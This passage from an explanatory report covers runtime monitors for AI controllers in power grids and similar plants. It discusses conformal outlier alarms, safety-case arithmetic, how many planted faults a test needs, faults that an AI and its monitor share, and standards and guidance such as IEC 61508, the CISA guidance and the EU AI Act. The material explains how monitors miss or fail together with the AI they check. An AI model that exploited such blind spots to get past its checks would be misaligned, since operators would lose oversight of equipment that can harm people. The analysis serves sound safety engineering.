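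For more disruptive responses, the outlier alarm can adjust how cautious the system is. A predicted danger should trigger the fallback even if the output looks normal, since a familiar situation can still be unsafe. If the alarm goes off but no danger is predicted, the system could ask again, record the case and widen its safety margin, for instance by slowing the car or narrowing the feeder's voltage band. If the prediction then crosses the wider margin, the fallback takes over earlier than usual.

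Kaakai and Raffi propose a related combination for industrial AI, with separate checks on the recent past, the present and the near future. The check on the past would find oscillations, for example, and the check on the future would find trends heading towards a limit. Their weld-inspection test covered only the check on the present. They also require that a monitor not share a dangerous failure mode with the AI it checks. Xia raised the same concern about physics checks on grid agents.

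An outlier alarm can be combined with a safety check only if danger is defined in terms that software can check, such as a distance or a voltage. An assistant that drafts maintenance advice has no such limit, and the harm depends on what a technician does with the advice. The system then has to rely on the outlier alarm alone, and holding the draft for a person to check is a better response than switching controllers.

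## What a monitor contributes to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It needs a limit on the share of dangerous outputs that the monitor misses or catches too late. The conformal guarantee instead limits how often the alarm goes off when outputs are normal. A monitor can stay within that limit and still miss almost every fault, as the detector with random scores did.

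False alarms do matter for safety, because an unnecessary switch to a fallback can cause harm. But they are usually the smaller problem. Suppose a real version of the simulated feeder had these figures, all of them assumed:

- The dispatcher sends 12 dangerous setpoints a year.
- The monitor misses 10% of them or flags them too late.
- When the fallback takes over in time, it fails to prevent harm in 1% of cases.
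- The monitor raises 35 false alarms a year, and one unnecessary switch in 10,000 causes harm.

The expected number of harmful events a year is then

12 × 0.10 + 12 × 0.90 × 0.01 + 35 × 0.0001 = 1.2 + 0.108 + 0.0035 ≈ 1.3

Missed faults cause over 90% of the harm and false alarms cause about 0.3%. If the monitor missed only 1% of dangerous setpoints, the total would fall to 0.24 events per year, or about one every four years. Making false alarms ten times rarer would hardly change the total.

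Calibrating on dangerous examples, as Feldman and colleagues did for test flights, limits missed warnings instead. But no theorem can prove that real faults resemble simulated ones.

### An argument for one grid AI

Suppose a utility wants to claim that its AI dispatcher will cause a harmful overvoltage less than once in 100 years. A monitor that misses 1% of dangerous setpoints still leaves one event every four years. The utility therefore adds a relay with its own voltage meter, which disconnects generators when the voltage is too high. If the relay fails independently in one case in 100, harmful events occur about once in 400 years.

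The argument needs at least these claims:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The engineers have identified every kind of dangerous setpoint. | Engineering judgement, helped by simulations of the feeder |
| The dispatcher sends at most 12 dangerous setpoints a year. | Testing and operating records |
| The monitor flags at least 99% of them before they take effect. | Testing with planted faults |
| The planted faults resemble real ones. | Engineering judgement |
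| At most 0.1% of normal setpoints set off the alarm. | Conformal theorem |
| Normal setpoints are exchangeable with the calibration set. | Testing, plus engineering judgement about future conditions |
| The fallback prevents harm in at least 99% of cases. | Testing, or a proof based on a model of the feeder |
| The relay fails independently of the dispatcher, monitor and fallback. | Engineering judgement, plus tests of everything they share |

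The theorem supports only one of the eight claims, and that claim depends on exchangeability. The claim also holds only on average over calibration sets, unless the engineers use a stricter calibration.

An assessor should probably spend the most time on the claims that rest on judgement, because the test results depend on them. If the planted faults are mostly unit errors but the real dispatcher tends to send stale setpoints, a 99% detection rate in the test is weak evidence of the detection rate in operation.

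### How many faults a test needs

To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of faults, engineers need to test it on 299 faults and see it detect all of them. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of detecting n independent faults in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. If the monitor misses one fault, engineers need 473 faults to support the same claim, and if it misses two, they need 628.

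To pass reliably, a monitor has to miss far fewer faults than the claim allows. One that misses 0.5% of faults has a 22% chance of detecting all 299, and one that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance. Engineers also have to choose the number of faults before testing. If they keep adding faults until the result looks good, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

The 299 faults must be independent. A drift that corrupts four successive messages counts as one fault. The monitor may also detect or miss faults together if they are planted on the same windy afternoon, so a test should spread them over different seasons, loads and equipment states.

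They must also be representative of the dangerous faults in the claim. In the grid study, 3 of 257 episodes in the forecaster and estimator led to an unsafe action. At that rate, collecting 299 dangerous episodes would take about 25,600 planted ones, or almost nine years of simulated operation at the study's eight episodes a day. A simulator can run that, but a real feeder with one serious fault a month would need 25 years to collect that many.

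Even 299 representative faults support only a claim about the monitor's average miss rate across all fault types. If 280 are unit errors and 19 are stale messages, a monitor that misses a tenth of all stale messages would still have a 14% chance of catching all 19. Supporting a separate claim that the miss rate is below 1% for each of the eight error types in Bahi and Masrur's benchmark would take 8 × 299 = 2,392 faults.

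Finally, a late alarm has to count as a miss. If the monitor flags all 299 faults but 20 of the alarms come too late for the fallback, its failure rate is about 7%, and the 95% upper limit is almost 10%.

### Comparing the monitor with IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for safety functions that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. It groups them into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that have to act no more than once a year, the 2010 edition defines the levels by the average probability of failing when needed. The last column shows how many faults a test would need to support each upper limit with 95% confidence, if the monitor detected all of them:

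| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Faults in the test |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to below 10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to below 1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to below 0.01% | about 30,000 |

A monitor that misses 10% of faults falls just outside the lowest level. Missing 9% would not be much better, because the failure probability covers the whole safety function, including the sensors, the computer and the fallback.

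This table also doesn't apply to the example, because the monitor has to act on 12 dangerous setpoints a year. For functions that have to act more than once a year, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. A monitor that misses 10% of the 12 setpoints fails 1.2 times a year (8,760 hours), which is about 14 times that limit. Even a monitor that misses 1% is slightly above the limit.

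These comparisons only give a sense of scale, because the failure rates in IEC 61508 describe random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. A detector's misses are systematic, since the same input produces the same miss every time. The standard controls systematic faults mainly through requirements on how engineers specify, develop and verify the system, so detecting 299 faults would not be enough to qualify a monitor for SIL 2.

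### New standards for AI in safety functions

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) says a third edition of IEC 61508 will replace the 2010 edition and clarify how the standard's scope relates to AI. A draft on the website of BSI, the British standards body, sorts AI software into "technology classes". Broadly, engineers can develop and check class I software with existing safety methods, while class II software needs additional ones. The draft applies directly to class I, but class II software must also meet ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new specification on AI and functional safety.

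That specification is still in preparation. Its first part will contain the requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body, this part will cover AI inside a safety function, non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will give examples and was still a committee draft when voting closed on April 11, 2026. For now, engineers have ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes risks and methods for the same three uses but sets no requirements.

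The difference between the first two uses affects monitor design. Ranking a score among stored scores is simple arithmetic, but in GridAnchor a neural network produces the score. If the safety case depends on that network to catch dangerous setpoints, the network is AI inside a safety function and probably too complex for class I. A check that calculates voltages from a grid model and compares them with fixed limits could count as a non-AI safety function.

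Engineers may find it easier to base the main safety claim on fixed limits and use the conformal alarm for early warning and diagnosis. A miss by the conformal monitor then matters less, but the monitor also adds less support to the safety case.

### Faults that the AI and its monitor share

Multiplying failure rates, as in the example with the relay, is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of ordinary faults, but 5% of all dangerous faults come from a source that misleads the monitor as well. It then misses

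0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%

of dangerous faults. Improving the monitor until it misses only 1% of ordinary faults still leaves 6%. Adding a second monitor that misses 10% of ordinary faults independently of the first also leaves 6%, if the shared source misleads all of them.

Shared faults can come from many sources besides the measurements and network records that Xia warned about. A stopped clock can make old data look current to both the dispatcher and its monitor. A verifier and the language model it checks may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. If they run on the same server, a crash can stop both, and if the system treats the absence of an alarm as acceptance, a bad setpoint sent just before the crash stays in force.

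Planting errors in the AI's messages does not reveal most of these faults, because the monitor still has correct measurements to compare them with. Engineers also need to corrupt whatever the AI and the monitor share, for example by shifting a meter reading, changing a line's capacity in the grid model or delaying the clock. When the line capacities in Rafy's grid check were wrong, it let through many unsafe commands.

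Giving the monitor its own meter and separate hardware removes two shared faults. Neither change helps if the same team misunderstood the voltage limits and wrote the error into both specifications. The IEC lists requirements on common cause failures (failures of several components for one reason) among the changes to part 2 of IEC 61508. Voting on that part closed on November 13, 2026.

### What CISA and its partners ask of operators

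The voluntary guidance that CISA and its partner agencies issued in December 2025 covers AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. For monitoring, it asks operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components and to set thresholds for safe behaviour. Operators should also know when the AI can fail and what rates of false positives and false negatives to expect. A conformal guarantee helps with the false positive rate, but operators have to estimate the false negative rate from tests.

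The guidance on human oversight distinguishes AI that gives advice from AI that controls equipment directly. A plant can put advice through the checks it already uses for changes. With direct control, problems can escalate before operators notice, so CISA recommends limiting active control without a person involved. Operators should also train staff to check the AI's results against other sensors and to keep the skills they need to run the plant manually.

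The guidance also asks for several failsafes:

- Operators should set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits.
- AI-enabled processes should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.
- Safety procedures and incident response plans should cover the AI's new ways of failing, including how to bypass or replace it.

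According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The dispatcher in the simulated feeder sends setpoints without human approval, and a real version of it would be hard to reconcile with this advice, however good its monitor. The Hangzhou arrangement, where human dispatchers issue the orders, fits the advice better.

### When the EU AI Act applies

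The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, including AI safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved their start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products under EU product-safety law, the new date is August 2, 2028. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

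Systems already in use before the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. A utility that installs an AI dispatcher in 2027 could therefore come under the rules later because of a major redesign.

The amended Act defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A monitor could meet this definition, but draft examples for power grids in the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* do not draw a clear line:

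| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in operating data for a person to check, for instance to improve later operation | No |
| Warns the control room of a coming outage, as one precaution among several | No |
| Forecasts energy demand, with safety functions handled separately | No |

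The Service Desk reasons that the outage warning system doesn't act by itself, isn't essential for safe operation, and doesn't cause an outage when a warning is wrong. The last point covers only false alarms. If operators come to rely on the warnings, a failure to warn could contribute to an outage.

A monitor that automatically blocks the dispatcher's setpoints would probably count as high-risk because it directly affects the supply, while one that only logs odd outputs for a monthly review probably would not. These are draft examples, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that even the final guidelines will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

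A provider of a high-risk system must build in automatic logging and human oversight, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and monitor the system after sale. Companies that use the system must also monitor its operation. The Act doesn't set a maximum rate of false alarms or missed faults. The Commission must publish guidance on post-sale monitoring plans by September 2, 2027, three months before the rules for critical infrastructure begin.

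### NIST's work on monitoring

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has mostly identified open problems so far. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers, focusing on generative AI, and found no trusted standards for monitoring methods. Workshop participants also asked how to set baselines and decide which deviations should trigger a review, and said it was unclear what to do once a monitor detects an anomaly.

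Operators can use conformal calibration to set thresholds if they have a suitable record of normal operation. It helps less with another problem in the NIST report, which is that the correct answers needed to check the AI's outputs often arrive late or never. Without those answers, an operator cannot count the faults the monitor missed.

NIST also plans guidance for critical infrastructure as part of its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) gives examples of what the guidance might cover, including plant-monitoring AI whose operators watch for conditions under which they haven't verified it, robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers, and optimizers that degrade gracefully and alert a supervisor.

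None of these laws and guidance documents requires conformal methods. The AI Act, the CISA guidance and the concept note don't mention them, and the published scope of TS 22440 doesn't name a statistical method. CISA's example of a monitor uses statistical process control, the family of methods that includes the original CUSUM, to find outliers in an AI's predictions of equipment downtime. Operators who choose a conformal monitor therefore have to justify it with their own evidence.

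### Records for an assessor

An assessor who wants to check that evidence would need at least these records:

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Calibration data | Source, dates, operating conditions, software versions, and every record that someone removed, with the reason |
| Alarm rule | The score, the threshold, what counts as one output, the response, and when the engineers fixed each of these |
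| Exchangeability tests | False-alarm rates on later normal data, by hour, season and type of output, and the correlation between successive scores |
| Fault tests | Each planted fault, why it is representative, whether the monitor detected it, and the delay |
| Recalibration log | Date, reason, data added or removed, and who approved the change |
| Alarm history | Every alarm, its cause, the response and how long it took |
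| Revalidation | New calibration and fault tests after each update to the AI, the score or the grid model |

The age of the calibration data matters as much as its size. Ten thousand records from before a new solar park opened may calibrate the monitor less well than one thousand from afterwards. An assessor should also check that the engineers chose the score and threshold before they saw the final test results.

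Exchangeability tests can detect a violation but cannot prove that there is none. For example, a monitor can pass every test in spring and then raise many false alarms in the first heat wave. The record should therefore state the test conditions and what happens when the plant operates outside them.

An alarm history with unusually few alarms can reveal a problem with the monitor. If the feeder's 1% monitor raised only 60 false alarms a year, far below the usual range of 190 to 550, the calibration set might contain faults, or part of the monitor might have stopped working. Either problem would make the monitor miss more faults.

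A monitor's alarm history cannot show how many faults it missed. Checking a random sample of accepted outputs helps little when faults are rare. If one accepted output in 100,000 is faulty, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing a fault. Regular drills are more informative. In a drill, an engineer can feed a known bad setpoint to a copy of the monitor that is disconnected from the equipment. With one independent, representative drill a day, collecting 299 results takes about ten months.

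A model update can make much of this evidence obsolete, because the new model needs new calibration data and may fail in new ways. On the feeder, collecting 2,700 calibration records takes four weeks, so an operator who updates the dispatcher every month would spend almost all the time recalibrating. Replaying saved inputs avoids this wait, and automated fault tests can run overnight. Engineers still have to decide whether the old faults represent the new model's mistakes, and add new faults where they don't.
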